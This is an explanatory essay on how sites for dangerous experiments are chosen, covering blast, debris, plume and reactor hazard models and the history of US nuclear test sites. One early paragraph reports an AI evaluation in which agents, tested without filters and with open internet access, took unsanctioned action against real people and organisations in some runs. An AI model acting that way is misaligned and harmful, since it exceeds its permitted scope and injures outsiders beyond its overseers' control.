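# Choosing Sites for Dangerous Experiments: Hazard Models, Isolation and Risky AI Evaluations

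## What does moving a dangerous experiment away achieve?

In 1950, officials looking for a place to test nuclear weapons inside the United States counted the people living downwind within 125 miles of three military ranges. Excluding Las Vegas, the Nevada range had the fewest, with 4,100, compared with over 15,000 around White Sands in New Mexico and over 350,000 around Dugway in Utah (Fehner and Gosling, *Battlefield of the Cold War*, 2006).

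Some experiments can harm people who take no part in them. Two common precautions are to run the experiment far from those people or to put a barrier around it, and governments have justified both by calculating what could get out and whom it would reach. Weapons tests are the best-known case. An explosion sends out blast and fragments, and a nuclear explosion also produces fallout, radioactive material that falls to the ground afterwards, sometimes hundreds of miles away.

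Early reactors raised a similar worry, because people had little experience of how they failed. In the late 1940s the safety advisers of the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the weapons and reactor programmes, told it to build experimental reactors at a remote station rather than at an existing laboratory. The AEC chose a site in Idaho. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Proving the Principle*, commissioner Sumner Pike explained that the commission did not want such work "next to a high school".

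Biologists study dangerous pathogens in high-containment laboratories, which are those at biosafety level 3 or 4 (the two strictest levels) or the equivalent for animal diseases. Some of these laboratories are on islands and others are in cities.

The newest case is the AI evaluation, a test of what an AI system can or will do. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions on computers. In its cyber tests, it has switched off the developers' misuse filters and left internet access open to measure the most an agent can do. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes one such evaluation in July 2026, in which agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. NDTV's *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI* reports that more than 200 researchers have since called for an air gap, meaning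 no network connection between the test environment and outside systems.

### From release to harm

In *Reactor Site Criteria* (1960), a letter to the AEC's chairman, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards explained how it judged a proposed reactor site. It assumed a serious accident had happened, then roughly estimated what radioactivity would be released, how much and how fast, how air and water would spread it, and how it would affect the people it reached. The committee called the release the "source term", a phrase still in use. *Source term*, from the NRC, today's US nuclear regulator, defines it to include any hazardous material, so the phrase can reasonably be extended to an escaped virus.

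A pathway is a route from the experiment to people, animals or outside systems, such as wind, water, an infected worker or a network connection. The chain runs from the source term, through a pathway, to exposed people and then to harm. A hazard analysis is a study of that whole chain, and a hazard model is the calculation within that analysis.

The committee's own figures show how much guesswork a source term can involve. Its standard accident released all the reactor's noble gases, some of its halogens (including iodine) and 1% of its non-volatile products into the outermost building, which then leaked at the rate it had been designed and tested for. The committee called the reasoning behind this "admittedly loose" and was reassured that the figures were large. It also assumed weather that was poor for dilution, rather than average.

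Each precaution acts at some point on the chain. In 1973 William Haddon, a physician who worked on road safety, sorted precautions against injury in a similar way. His fifth strategy was to separate people from the danger "in space or time". His first example of this, in a passage reprinted in *Preventing injuries by understanding energy damage* (Runyan and Baker, 2009), was the evacuation of the Bikini islanders before American nuclear tests. Moving the people breaks the chain at the same place as moving the experiment. *Tools to Assess and Reduce Injury Risk (Part 1)* lists all his strategies, which also include reducing the amount of the hazard, preventing its release, putting up a barrier and countering damage already done.

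The Nevada planning included examples of most of these. A smaller bomb has a smaller source term. Firing it from a tall tower also helps, because the rising column of hot gas then draws up less soil to fall back as fallout. Timing affects the pathway, so the planners wanted a wind blowing away from Las Vegas and no rain near the site for ten hours after a shot, because rain can bring radioactive material down in concentrated patches. The physicist Enrico Fermi suggested that people likely to get a dose near the upper limit should stay indoors and take showers, which lowers the dose but leaves them in the path of the cloud. Evacuation takes them out of the path, and Fehner and Gosling explain that the 125 miles came from planning for it, as the area that officials might have to empty on ten hours' notice.

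Distance is harder to classify because it reduces harm in several ways. A cloud thins as it travels, and short-lived radioactivity decays on the way, so each person it reaches receives a smaller dose. If the cloud takes hours to arrive, there are also hours to warn people. Remote places also have few inhabitants. A site can have one of these advantages without the others. A laboratory on a small island a mile from a large port has an empty shore around it, but a cloud would thin very little before reaching the port. A cloud from a test range 100 miles upwind of a city would thin much more, but it could still reach a great many people.

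### Distance and containment

Containment uses barriers to keep a hazard in. Distance protects people from a hazard that gets out, provided it weakens before it reaches them or never reaches anyone. Authorities can enforce this distance by keeping the public out of an area around the experiment, called an exclusion zone.

The choice between distance and containment depends largely on how well anyone understands the possible accidents. A barrier has to withstand the accident that actually occurs, so its designers need to know roughly what to expect. The 1960 committee assumed in its standard accident that the outer building would hold, but wrote that it was "more confident, but not certain" that failing equipment would tear rather than shatter and throw out missiles. It then checked the site again assuming the building had failed completely, because distance was the backup if containment didn't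 work. For the same reason, the committee wanted reactors of novel design at isolated sites, with the degree of isolation depending on how much experience there was.

When the Atomic Energy Commission proposed siting rules in 1961, critics, including some reactor builders, objected that the draft relied too much on isolation and left too little room to replace it with engineered safeguards. *Reactor Site Criteria* (1962) dropped the sample calculation that had annoyed them but kept the policy of siting reactors away from dense populations. It postponed a proper weighing of safeguards against isolation until plants had been running for some time. That order seems right because distance, though it costs money and is inconvenient, requires less knowledge of how things go wrong than engineered safeguards do.

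Distance does not work equally well on every hazard, though. Debris from an explosion has a maximum range. American rules for rocket launches, set out in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Safety criteria* and the provisions that follow them, therefore let an operator clear an area so large that the vehicle lacks the energy for any hazard to reach its edge. (The rules call this "physical containment", but in the sense used here it is distance.) A radioactive cloud has no maximum range and only gets thinner as it spreads. A pathogen can multiply when it arrives, so even a small dose far away may be just the beginning of the harm. A command sent over a network connection can cross an ocean as easily as a room.

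### One person's risk and everyone's

"Safer" can mean that each person faces a smaller risk, or that fewer people in total are likely to be harmed. Moving an experiment can improve one without changing the other.

The 1960 committee set a limit of about 25 rems (an older unit of radiation dose) for any member of the public in the standard accident. For large groups, it added up everyone's doses, in a unit called the man-rem, and considered a ceiling of 4 million. If a million people each received 5 rems, each dose would be far below the individual limit, but the total would be 5 million man-rems and the site would fail. The second limit was meant to account for the leukaemia and genetic damage that the committee expected across a large exposed population, even when each person's risk was small.

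Launch rules have the same pair of limits today. The Code of Federal Regulations allows a risk of at most one in a million per launch to any individual member of the public, and at most 0.0001 expected casualties among the public as a whole. A hundred people who each bear the maximum individual risk reach the collective limit, so if 10,000 people live under the flight path, their average risk can be at most a hundredth of the individual limit.

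### An invented example

Suppose that a laboratory runs a test with a 1% chance of releasing something harmful. The wind blows towards the nearest town 10% of the time, and of the people exposed, 1% come to harm. All these numbers are made up. If the town has 100,000 inhabitants, the expected harm per test is

0.01 × 0.10 × 100,000 × 0.01 = 1 person.

If the laboratory moves to a place where the nearest town has 4,000 inhabitants and nothing else changes, the answer is 0.04. An event tree is a diagram that splits the accident into these successive steps, with a probability on each branch. Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if each one is estimated given the steps before it. If a storm both damages the building and blows towards the town, for example, 10% is the wrong probability for the wind direction.

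| | One test near the large town | One test near the small town | 25 tests near the small town |
|---|---|---|---|
| People exposed if a release meets the wrong wind | 100,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Chance of at least one such release | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 40 |
| People harmed by each such release | 1,000 | 40 | 40 |
| Expected number of people harmed | 1 | 0.04 | 1 |
| Risk to each inhabitant | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 4,000 |

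The move cuts the expected harm by a factor of 25, and it does nothing for any individual. Someone in the small town runs exactly the risk that someone in the large town ran before. (A real move would probably add some dilution as well and so lower the 1%; the example holds that figure still to show what the head count does alone.)

An expected harm of one person per test also sounds milder than it is, because 999 tests out of 1,000 harm nobody and the remaining one harms 1,000 people. This is why the 1960 committee required, separately from its dose limits, that even the most serious accident possible should not kill a catastrophic number of people. The small town does better by this standard, since an accident there would harm 40 people instead of 1,000.

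In the last column, the remote site is so convenient that the laboratory runs 25 tests there for every one it would have run near the large town. The expected harm is back to one person, and 4,000 people now bear all of it. Growth on that scale is plausible. The first series that weapons designers planned for Nevada, in December 1950, had three to five shots, and Fehner and Gosling report that the United States had conducted 120 tests there by the end of 1958. Nobody can say how many of those tests would have taken place anyway at a more distant site, so these figures don't show how much Nevada's convenience increased testing. Still, a figure for harm per test is of little use without the number of tests.

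The population around a site can also change. People who commented on the AEC's proposed rules complained that the rules did not indicate how growth around a reactor might affect an already approved site. In the example, a small town that grew to 100,000 people would cancel the benefit of the move even if the laboratory changed nothing.

The calculation also covers only harm carried by the wind. Suppose that the experiment involves an infectious disease, and that in one test out of 10,000 a worker catches it without noticing, travels home to a distant city and starts an outbreak that harms 1,000 people (again, invented numbers). That adds 0.1 to the expected harm per test, wherever the laboratory is. Expected harm at the remote site rises from 0.04 to 0.14, with most of it now coming from a pathway the first calculation left out. Expected harm at the site near the large town is then about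 8 times as high as at the remote site, instead of 25 times. Moving the laboratory further into the desert would not reduce the added 0.1, but protective equipment or a quarantine for staff might.

A site survey compares candidate places, usually by screening out the unsuitable ones and ranking the rest. Safety is only part of what it considers. The siting guide of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has separate criteria for screening and for ranking, and a further class unrelated to safety. A hazard analysis starts from the experiment. The US Department of Energy's *Hazard Analysis* defines it as covering the complete range of accidents that could expose the public, workers or the environment to hazardous materials. It can therefore identify risks to workers that a count of neighbours would miss.

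A survey can therefore pick the best place on a list without showing that it is good enough. In December 1950, the official who recommended Nevada told the AEC that the site "most nearly satisfies" the criteria, but also that nowhere in the continental United States was a completely satisfactory substitute for the overseas test sites. Judging whether Nevada was safe enough required a prediction about fallout that included the right exposure pathways.

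So we can conclude little about a site's safety from a low population count alone. For each site and experiment below, we also need to find out what the analysts predicted, what they left out, and what happened.

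## How is a safe distance calculated?

In the invented example above, moving the laboratory changed only the number of its neighbours. Distance can also reduce the harm to each neighbour. Engineers calculate how fast the harm falls with a different formula for each kind of hazard, because blast waves, falling metal and gas clouds weaken in different ways. In every case, somebody also has to decide how much harm is acceptable at the edge of the safe distance, since the formulas don't determine that.

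### Blast

People who store explosives use a rule called quantity-distance, in which the required separation depends on the weight of explosive. In the current American military standard, the Department of Defense's *Defense Explosives Safety Regulation 6055.09* (2025), the basic formula is

D = K × ∛W

where D is the distance in feet and W is the weight of explosive in pounds. K is a number that officials choose according to how much damage they are willing to accept.

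The cube root appears because a blast wave spreads through a volume of air. Eight times as much explosive can raise eight times the volume to the same pressure. A sphere with eight times the volume has only twice the radius, so the distance to any given pressure doubles.

For ordinary inhabited buildings, K is 40 as long as the store holds no more than 100,000 lb. A store of 64,000 lb is convenient to work with because its cube root is exactly 40, so the nearest house has to be 40 × 40 = 1,600 feet away. The same 64,000 lb gives these distances for other values of K:

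| K | Distance for 64,000 lb | Peak pressure (pounds per square inch) | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 360 ft | 12 | Near-total destruction of ordinary buildings; severe injuries or deaths |
| 18 | 720 ft | 3.5 | Damage that may reach half a building's replacement cost or more |
| 24 | 960 ft | 2.3 | Damage of about 20% of replacement cost |
| 40 | 1,600 ft | 1.2 | Damage of about 5% of replacement cost |
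| 328 | 13,120 ft | 0.07 | Under 1% of large windows facing the blast break |

At K = 40, the people in the house are well protected from death or serious injury, but their windows will probably break. The Department of Defense estimates the chance of breakage at 85% for a small pane facing the explosion and 100% for larger ones, and flying glass can injure people. The house would have to be about two and a half miles away for nearly all the large windows to survive. The "safe" distance of 1,600 feet is a compromise between damage and the cost of land.

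Doubling the distance to 3,200 feet allows about 262,000 lb under the department's standard, roughly four times the original store. If K stayed at 40, it would allow eight times as much, or 512,000 lb. The department raises K gradually from 40 to 50 between 100,000 and 250,000 lb because the pressure from a very large explosion lasts longer and so does more damage at the same peak. The eightfold rule describes blast waves well but would mislead anyone laying out a large depot.

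Barriers can replace some of the distance. For a standard earth-covered store holding 64,000 lb, K drops to 35 at the front, which gives a distance of 1,400 feet. Above 250,000 lb, the department requires the same separation from houses for covered and uncovered stores.

The formula also leaves out fragments. With 1,000 lb of explosive, K = 40 gives 400 feet, but pieces of casing or building can fly much farther. For charges from 451 to 30,000 lb, the department therefore sets a general minimum of 1,250 feet, which an operator can reduce with a structural analysis. Bare explosives in the open, with nothing around them to break up, need only the blast distance. At about 30,000 lb, the formula gives 1,243 feet, nearly the same as the minimum for fragments.

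Fragments can land even beyond the fragment distance. The department counts a fragment as hazardous if it strikes with at least 58 foot-pounds of energy, and it sets that distance at the point where hazardous fragments thin out to one per 600 square feet. Someone who takes up 6 square feet would have about a 1% chance of being hit there.

The minimum falls to 900 feet in thinly populated places if the charge is no larger than 11,400 lb and no more than 25 people are in any 45-degree sector between 900 and 1,250 feet from it. The limit on people restricts the number of casualties but not the risk to each person. Roads usually need only 60% of the distance required for houses, but a route carrying 10,000 or more car or rail passengers a day needs the full distance.

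The weakest part of the calculation is usually W. Suppose a depot holds two separate stacks of 64,000 lb. If they explode within about 160 milliseconds of each other, their blast waves can merge, and the depot has to count them as a single charge of 128,000 lb. That raises the required distance to about 2,140 feet. A distance of 1,600 feet is enough only if somebody has correctly judged that one stack won't set off the other that quickly. The formula also leaves out the probability of an explosion, so it gives the same distance for a well-run store as for a badly run one. However, the department allows a separate risk-based analysis for sites that can't meet the standard distances.

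Rocket motors are a more obvious gap, because a fire can ignite them and send them well past the nearest houses. The Department of Defense disregards their flight range when it sets distances because it considers it impractical to keep everyone that far away.

### Rocket debris

An experimental rocket in flight raises the same difficulty on a larger scale, since it may cross an ocean before it fails. Its operator can clear people from the area around the launch pad but usually not from everywhere that debris might land. The usual approach is to estimate the average number of people whom the debris would kill or injure, called the expected casualties. In its simplest form the calculation is

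E = Σ pᵢ × nᵢ × A

where the symbol Σ means "add up over all the areas where debris could land". For each area i, pᵢ is the probability that debris lands there and nᵢ is the number of people per square kilometre. A is the casualty area, meaning the total ground on which the falling pieces would hurt anyone present. (Real analyses also allow for buildings that shelter people, different sizes of debris, explosions on impact and toxic gases.)

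Suppose that a rocket has a 1% chance of dropping debris on an island with 50 people per square kilometre and a 1 in 10,000 chance of dropping it on a town with 2,000 per square kilometre, and that the debris would endanger 0.001 square kilometres in total. The island contributes 0.01 × 50 × 0.001 = 0.0005 expected casualties, and the town contributes 0.0001 × 2,000 × 0.001 = 0.0002. The total, 0.0007, is seven times the American limit of 0.0001 per launch. Moving the flight path to avoid the island would still leave the risk to the town, which is twice the limit even though the town is a hundred times less likely to be hit than the island.

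People in aircraft don't count towards that limit. Instead, the Code of Federal Regulations requires the operator to arrange for enough airspace to be closed that the probability of dangerous debris striking an aircraft is at most one in a million. People on ships now count towards the total, but the older rule, reproduced in LegalFix's *Section 417.107*, left them out too. Workers at neighbouring launch sites have looser limits, ten times the public's for each individual and twice the public's for the group.

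All these limits depend on an estimate of how likely the rocket is to fail, which is probably the least certain number in the analysis for a new rocket. A further requirement partly avoids this problem. The operator must show that no reasonably foreseeable failure would cause more than 0.001 expected casualties if it happened, use a means of aborting the flight, or demonstrate that the vehicle is reliable enough. In the invented example, debris reaching the island would cause 50 × 0.001 = 0.05 expected casualties, so the operator couldn't meet the 0.001 condition however rare the failure was. If a failure would cause more than 0.01 expected casualties, any abort system has to meet the stricter of two engineering standards.

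The seventh test flight of SpaceX's Starship, a very large experimental rocket, shows how these plans work in practice. On 16 January 2025, the upper stage broke up after launch from Boca Chica, Texas, and debris fell around the Turks and Caicos Islands. SpaceX said afterwards that any surviving pieces "would have fallen into the designated hazard area" (Via Satellite, 2025). But the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses American launches, had activated a "debris response area" and rerouted aircraft. According to the broadcaster KEYT, the FAA does this only when debris falls outside the areas it closed in advance.

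These accounts may both be true. SpaceX later said, in a statement quoted by Gizmodo, that the debris stayed within "pre-coordinated response areas". This most likely means that some debris fell outside the airspace closed before launch but inside a larger region that controllers had prepared to close if something went wrong. The larger region protects aircraft only if controllers can clear it in time. During the January closure, several pilots asked to divert because they were running low on fuel while waiting outside. Nobody was hurt, and Patton (2025), in *FAA Starship Flight 7 Mishap Investigation Closed*, reported one confirmed case of minor damage, to a vehicle on the islands.

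The eighth flight also failed, in early March. The failure disrupted about 240 airline flights, and more than two dozen of them had to divert because of concern about debris, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US FAA approves licence modifications for SpaceX Starship Flight 9 mission* (2025). For the ninth flight, the FAA extended the aircraft hazard area from about 885 to 1,600 nautical miles. Flying's *FAA Approves SpaceX Starship Return to Flight With New Safety Considerations* attributes the change to a revised safety analysis and the planned reuse of a booster. O'Kane's *SpaceX’s Starship cleared to return to flight with expanded ‘hazard areas’* (2025) explains that two failures had raised the estimated probability of another, which required a larger area.

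Two failures in a row show how much of a "safe" area can depend on one uncertain number, because the islands and the air routes did not move, though the failures don't prove that the earlier estimate was wrong. The people exposed also lived outside the country that issued the licence. Britain asked the US State Department to change the ninth flight's path to protect British territories in the Caribbean, according to reporting cited in *SpaceX gets updated Starship launch license but still awaits Flight 9 approval*.

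The FAA let SpaceX increase its Boca Chica launches from 5 to as many as 25 a year. The casualty limits apply to each launch separately, so 25 launches at the limit add up to 0.0025 expected casualties a year, compared with 0.0005 for 5 launches.

More of the risk may also come from flight over land. An FAA assessment of new flight paths describes Starships returning to Texas from the west, affecting air routes that cover about 3,700 nautical miles across Mexico, Texas, Arizona, New Mexico and California. Klotz's *FAA Authorizes A Wider Swath For Starship Ops* reports that the agency has also approved a wider operating area for flights from Boca Chica. The calculated risk depends more on the estimate of reliability when a rocket flies over inhabited land, because an empty ocean adds nothing to the sum, whatever the chance of failure.

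### Airborne releases

Gas, smoke and fine droplets travel with the wind, so the next calculation has to predict how much they thin out on the way. The standard hazard model for a steady release is the Gaussian plume equation. It is "Gaussian" because the concentration across the cloud follows a bell curve, highest in the middle and falling away on both sides. Cimbala (2014), in *Gaussian Plume Model and Dispersion Coefficients*, gives one version for ground that absorbs whatever touches it and another for ground that reflects it back into the air. With reflection, the equation is

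C = Q / (2π u σy σz) × exp(−y² / 2σy²) × [exp(−(z − H)² / 2σz²) + exp(−(z + H)² / 2σz²)]

The symbols are less forbidding than they look:

- C is the concentration at the point of interest, for example in grams per cubic metre.
- Q is the release rate, for example in grams per second. This is the source term.
- u is the wind speed in metres per second.
- y is the distance sideways from the centre of the plume, and z is the height above the ground.
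- H is the effective height of the release, which is the height of the chimney or leak plus any rise of the hot gas above it.
- σy and σz (sigma-y and sigma-z) are the widths of the bell curves sideways and vertically, in metres. Both grow with x, the distance downwind.
- exp means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power in the brackets.

The first fraction represents dilution. A faster wind stretches each second's release over a longer length of air, and larger spreads distribute it over a larger cross-section. The next factor reduces the concentration for someone standing off to one side. The two terms in square brackets describe the vertical bell curve and its reflection from the ground.

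For a release at ground level and a person standing directly downwind, y, z and H are all zero, and the equation shrinks to

C = Q / (π u σy σz)

Everything now depends on the spreads. Meteorologists sort the weather into classes from A, in which sunshine stirs the air strongly, to F, a clear and nearly still night with very little mixing. For each class, a pair of simple formulas gives σy and σz at any distance. The usual values for open country are Pasquill's estimates as restated by Gifford, which are also the basis of the *Workbook of Atmospheric Dispersion Estimates*, a standard manual. For a release of one gram per second at ground level they give approximately:

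| | Class D (overcast), wind 5 m/s | Class F (clear night), wind 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Spreads at 1 km, sideways and vertical | 68 m and 31.5 m | 34 m and 14 m |
| Concentration at 1 km | 30 micrograms per m³ | 330 micrograms per m³ |
| Spreads at 10 km, sideways and vertical | 533 m and 133 m | 266 m and 46 m |
| Concentration at 10 km | 0.9 micrograms per m³ | 13 micrograms per m³ |

Moving ten times as far away cuts the concentration by a factor of about 33 in overcast weather and 26 on a clear night. The weather matters almost as much, since at a fixed distance the concentration is 11 to 14 times higher on a clear night than on an overcast day. A town 10 km away on a clear night gets nearly half the concentration that a town 1 km away gets in ordinary overcast weather. This is why the reactor committee in 1960 assumed poor weather for dilution. An analyst who used average weather could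 pick a distance that was too short on many nights of the year.

The benefit of distance also shrinks when we count everyone's exposure rather than one person's. The overcast plume is nearly eight times as wide at 10 km as at 1 km. If population density is the same at both distances, nearly eight times as many people are in the plume, and each breathes in a thirty-third as much. The combined exposure of everyone along a kilometre of the plume's path therefore falls only by a factor of about four, because most of the dilution at these distances comes from the plume spreading sideways over more people. A remote site avoids this problem only if the land downwind is also empty.

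The equation works best in a steady wind over flat, uniform ground. It fails in calm air, because u is in the denominator and the predicted concentration becomes infinite as the wind drops to zero. In reality the gas pools around the source or drifts in no particular direction. The version above also ignores rain, which washes material out of the plume, making the air farther downwind cleaner and the ground underneath much dirtier. Fallout needs a separate calculation because its particles drop out of the cloud at different speeds. The calculated plume stays straight even if the wind turns after an hour and bends the real one. Hills and valleys can also steer a cloud or trap it.

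Analysts can address some of these problems by splitting a release into short periods with different winds or adding a term for washout. A layer of warm air can limit upward mixing, and a British report distributed by ADMLC (2014), a committee of users of these methods, includes a way to treat that layer as a second reflecting surface. But Venkatram (2008) explains that the standard curves for the spreads come from measurements in two field studies, one in rural Nebraska and one in the St. Louis urban area. He introduces the curves to justify AERMOD, a newer dispersion program that treats turbulence better. Using the Nebraska curves for a mountain valley or a coast means assuming that the air there mixes as it does over a prairie.

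Even in good conditions, the equation predicts an average over many releases in similar weather. An appendix to the same British report covers how accurate that average is and how widely individual cases scatter around it. The scatter matters when siting a single dangerous experiment, because the wind that day may carry a release differently from the average.

### Reactors

For reactors, the AEC began with a rule that needed no weather data at all. In 1950 its safety advisers, then called the Reactor Safeguard Committee, recommended that nobody should live within a radius of

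R = 0.01 × √P

where R is in miles and P is the reactor's thermal power (its heat output) in kilowatts. A test reactor of 30 megawatts, or 30,000 kilowatts, would need 1.7 miles. A large modern power reactor produces about 3,000 megawatts of heat, which is 3 million kilowatts. The square root of 3 million is about 1,730, so R is about 17 miles.

Because the radius of the exclusion zone grows with the square root of the reactor's power, its area is proportional to power, at about a third of a square mile per megawatt. A 3,000-megawatt reactor would therefore need a zone of over 900 square miles. The rule was workable for a few small experimental reactors on government land, but it would have been a serious obstacle for an industry that wanted to sell electricity to cities.

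In 1949 the AEC had chosen a proving ground on Idaho's Snake River plain, where the navy had tested guns and explosives, as its reactor test station over a site at Fort Peck in Montana. The station had room for many reactors with space between them, and under the 1950 rule a 30-megawatt reactor would take up very little of that room.

Remoteness had a practical limit, though, because workers had to live within reach of the site. During the war, the builders of the first nuclear plants had put up entire towns to house workers at isolated sites, and the AEC had inherited the running of them. By 1950 it had decided that new sites must have enough existing communities nearby to avoid the need for more such towns. In Idaho the staff could commute from towns such as Idaho Falls.

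The 1950 rule treated all reactors of the same power alike. A reactor inside a strong, nearly airtight building needed the same 17 miles as one inside a shed. In 1962 the AEC replaced the rule with limits on the radiation dose that people could receive in an assumed accident, and it let applicants take credit for the building. They had to work out three distances, which an AEC announcement kept by the NRC describes:

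1. The exclusion area, where the reactor's operator controls all activity and people would not normally live. Someone standing at its edge for the first two hours of the accident must receive no more than 25 rems to the whole body, or 300 rems to the thyroid from radioactive iodine.
2. The low population zone around it, with few enough residents that officials could evacuate or otherwise protect them. The same dose limits apply at its outer edge, but for someone who stays there while the whole cloud passes.
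3. The distance to the nearest dense population centre of more than 25,000 people, which must be at least one and a third times the distance to the outer edge of the low population zone.

A containment building that holds can dilute a release more than any practical distance could. If it leaks 0.1% of its contents a day, roughly one part in 12,000 gets out in two hours. On the overcast-weather figures above, going ten times as far away dilutes a cloud by a factor of 33. To dilute it by 12,000 with distance alone, we would have to go nearly 500 times as far, well beyond the range where the plume equation is valid. But if a site is chosen on the assumption that the building will hold, and the building fails, people nearby have very little distance to protect them.

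The distances also depended more on existing practice than the calculation makes it appear. In a worked example published alongside the rule, the AEC described its method as giving distances "generally consistent with current siting practices", a point repeated in FindLaw's text of the regulation. The AEC had picked assumptions that roughly reproduced the sites it was already approving. This was a reasonable way to keep the new rule from upsetting existing plans, but it means that agreement between the calculated distances and the approved sites is no evidence that either was safe.

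In the rule's first section, the AEC admitted that it had too little experience to write detailed numerical standards. An earlier draft called the event that an applicant should analyse the "maximum credible accident". Analysts leave any accident they don't consider credible out of the dose calculation, so it can't enlarge the exclusion area.

American regulations still apply the 1962 scheme to older plants. The rules for applications since 1997 have a similar structure, but they set a single limit of 25 rems on the combined dose to different organs, and the applicant has to calculate the dose at the edge of the exclusion area over the worst two hours instead of the first two. The current rules also state a general preference for sites with low population density, away from very densely populated centres.

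NRC guidance advises against a site where the average population density within any radius up to 20 miles exceeds 500 people per square mile, either when the site is approved or within about five years afterwards. Looking five years ahead partly addresses the old complaint that siting rules ignored population growth, but a plant may run for decades. The guidance is not a regulation, so an applicant can still argue for a more densely populated site.

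Designers of small reactors have pressed for more flexibility, since 20 miles makes little sense for a reactor that could release very little radioactive material. The NRC has since offered an alternative in which the population density limit applies out to twice the distance at which someone is predicted to receive 1 rem in the month after an accident. A siting report by Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) also discusses building reactors underground as an alternative to distance.

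The 1950 rule would have kept the area within 17 miles of a 3,000-megawatt reactor empty. At 500 people per square mile, about 470,000 people could live there. Their protection depends mainly on the reactor's safety systems and containment building, and on whether the analysts were right about which accidents are credible.

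## How were nuclear test sites chosen?

A nuclear bomb tested above ground has no containment building, so planners relied on distance and weather for safety. They chose their first site before anyone had seen a nuclear explosion. American officials chose four sites between 1944 and 1950, and in that time fallout went from a late concern to the first item on their list of criteria. But they also favoured land that the government already held and that weapons designers could easily reach.

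### New Mexico, 1944

In the spring of 1944, the physicist Kenneth Bainbridge began looking for a place to test the plutonium bomb that Los Alamos, the wartime weapons laboratory in New Mexico, was designing. According to the Department of Energy's *Trinity Test Site*, the laboratory's own mesa was too small for the explosion, and a blast there would have drawn attention to secret work. Bainbridge's committee, which included the laboratory's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, picked eight candidates from maps. Four were in New Mexico, two in California, one in Colorado and one on the sand bars off the Texas coast. *Los Alamos*, a history of the laboratory, describes how committee members then inspected several of them by car or plane.

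*Trinity* (Bainbridge, 1976) lists the criteria for the site of the first nuclear test. The site had to be flat, so that hills would not distort the blast measurements, with clear air for the cameras and light wind. It had to be close enough to Los Alamos to save travelling time, but security officers also wanted the two places kept completely separate. It also had to be far enough from ranches and settlements to avoid endangering them with the bomb's radioactive products.

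The final two candidates for the Trinity site were a desert training area near Rice, California, and the Jornada del Muerto, a valley in southern New Mexico. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, ruled out California, reportedly because General Patton was using the land and Groves refused to deal with him. In September 1944, the air force let the committee look for a block of about 18 by 24 miles inside its Alamogordo Bombing Range, and the committee chose the north-west corner.

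At Trinity, the nearest home to the north and west was at least 12 miles away, and the nearest towns were 27 to 30 miles away. Fehner and Gosling, historians at the Department of Energy, put the nearest home outside the site at 20 miles. Bainbridge justified the 12 miles on the grounds that ranchers' windows should survive the blast at that distance even if the bomb worked perfectly. His account of the choice gives no comparable distance for fallout, but about 30 years later he wrote that the area had to be remote so that people could be evacuated if there was fallout or if a failed bomb scattered plutonium.

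The source term was also very uncertain. Six days before the test, the planners put the most probable yield at 4,000 tons of TNT, and their plans covered a range from 100 to 10,000 tons. The bomb exploded with the force of about 21,000 tons, roughly five times the forecast. Bainbridge says the precautions for people and buildings allowed for more than the planned range.

The planners realised only as the test approached that fallout could endanger nearby towns. Groves was particularly worried about legal liability. Army agents mapped everyone living within 40 miles, and the planners prepared to evacuate people if radiation rose too high. The agents missed several ranch families, who were then exposed to heavy fallout. Stafford Warren, the project's chief medical officer, told Groves afterwards that the site was too small for another such test except under very special conditions. He wanted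 a site with no one living within at least 150 miles, a circle of about 70,700 square miles, or more than half the area of New Mexico.

### Bikini and Enewetak

In the middle of the Pacific, the United States could come closer to Warren's empty circle. In 1946, the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to find out what nuclear weapons would do to ships. They chose Bikini, an atoll in the Marshall Islands, and the experience of radiation at Trinity and in Japan strongly influenced their choice. Bikini was far from large populations, and its sheltered lagoon of well over 200 square miles was big enough for a target fleet and its support ships.

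The military moved Bikini's 162 inhabitants to another atoll. They later lived on Rongerik, which was too small and barren to support them, and the United States seems to have done little to help. When this became public in the autumn of 1947, the protests were strong enough that United Nations action seemed possible. Under a hazard analysis limited to blast and radiation, the removal would have counted as a complete success because nobody was left on the atoll to be exposed. Such an analysis would have missed the harm the islanders suffered from living on land that could not support them.

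By then the AEC needed a site for Sandstone, its 1948 test series. Some officials considered returning to New Mexico, but General Dwight Eisenhower warned that a site inside the country would frighten the public. The AEC's chairman, David Lilienthal, added that testing at Trinity would first require lengthy studies of the upper atmosphere. The State Department objected to using the Marshall Islands, which the United States held under a trust agreement with the United Nations. The agreement allowed military use but also made the United States responsible for the islanders' welfare.

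The planners chose the Pacific anyway, but Bikini's islands were too small for the instruments the weapons designers wanted, so they had to choose between two larger atolls. Kwajalein had working air and naval bases, which would have saved money, while Enewetak was more isolated, with less rain and more widely spread land. Fehner and Gosling suggest that the number of people to be relocated may have decided it in Enewetak's favor, since Enewetak had 142 inhabitants and Kwajalein about five times as many.

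Testing in the Pacific had other drawbacks. At its peak, Sandstone involved nearly 10,000 military personnel. The task force carried most of the country's skilled bomb designers and a good part of its scarce bomb material across the ocean. The ships zigzagged behind a screen of destroyers because the government feared a Soviet attack, and officials in Washington discussed calling them back. The humid air was bad for electronic and photographic equipment, and rain and high-altitude winds were hard to forecast. After the tests, crews destroyed most of what they had built so that nobody could learn the results from it.

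General John Hull, who commanded the task force, returned home and recommended that the government consider a site in the United States. The AEC's *Report by the Director of Military Application* of December 1950 gives his reasons as the long supply lines and the experience of working offshore.

### Could tests be safe inside the United States?

Frederick Reines, a Los Alamos physicist, concluded in *Spread of Radioactive Contamination from a Tower-Burst Atomic Bomb* (1947) that a distance of 20 miles would protect people from every effect of a 100-kiloton bomb except fallout and perhaps some broken glass. He thought fallout was the one hazard that did not weaken with distance "in a reasonably predictable way".

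Reines explained that the explosion turns the bomb and its tower into vapour, and the rising fireball sucks in dust from the ground. The radioactive vapour condenses on the dust grains, which are heavy enough to fall out as the cloud drifts. He expected that without the dust, the particles would be much finer and might need about 40 days to fall 20,000 feet. By then the wind would have spread them through hundreds or thousands of cubic miles of air.

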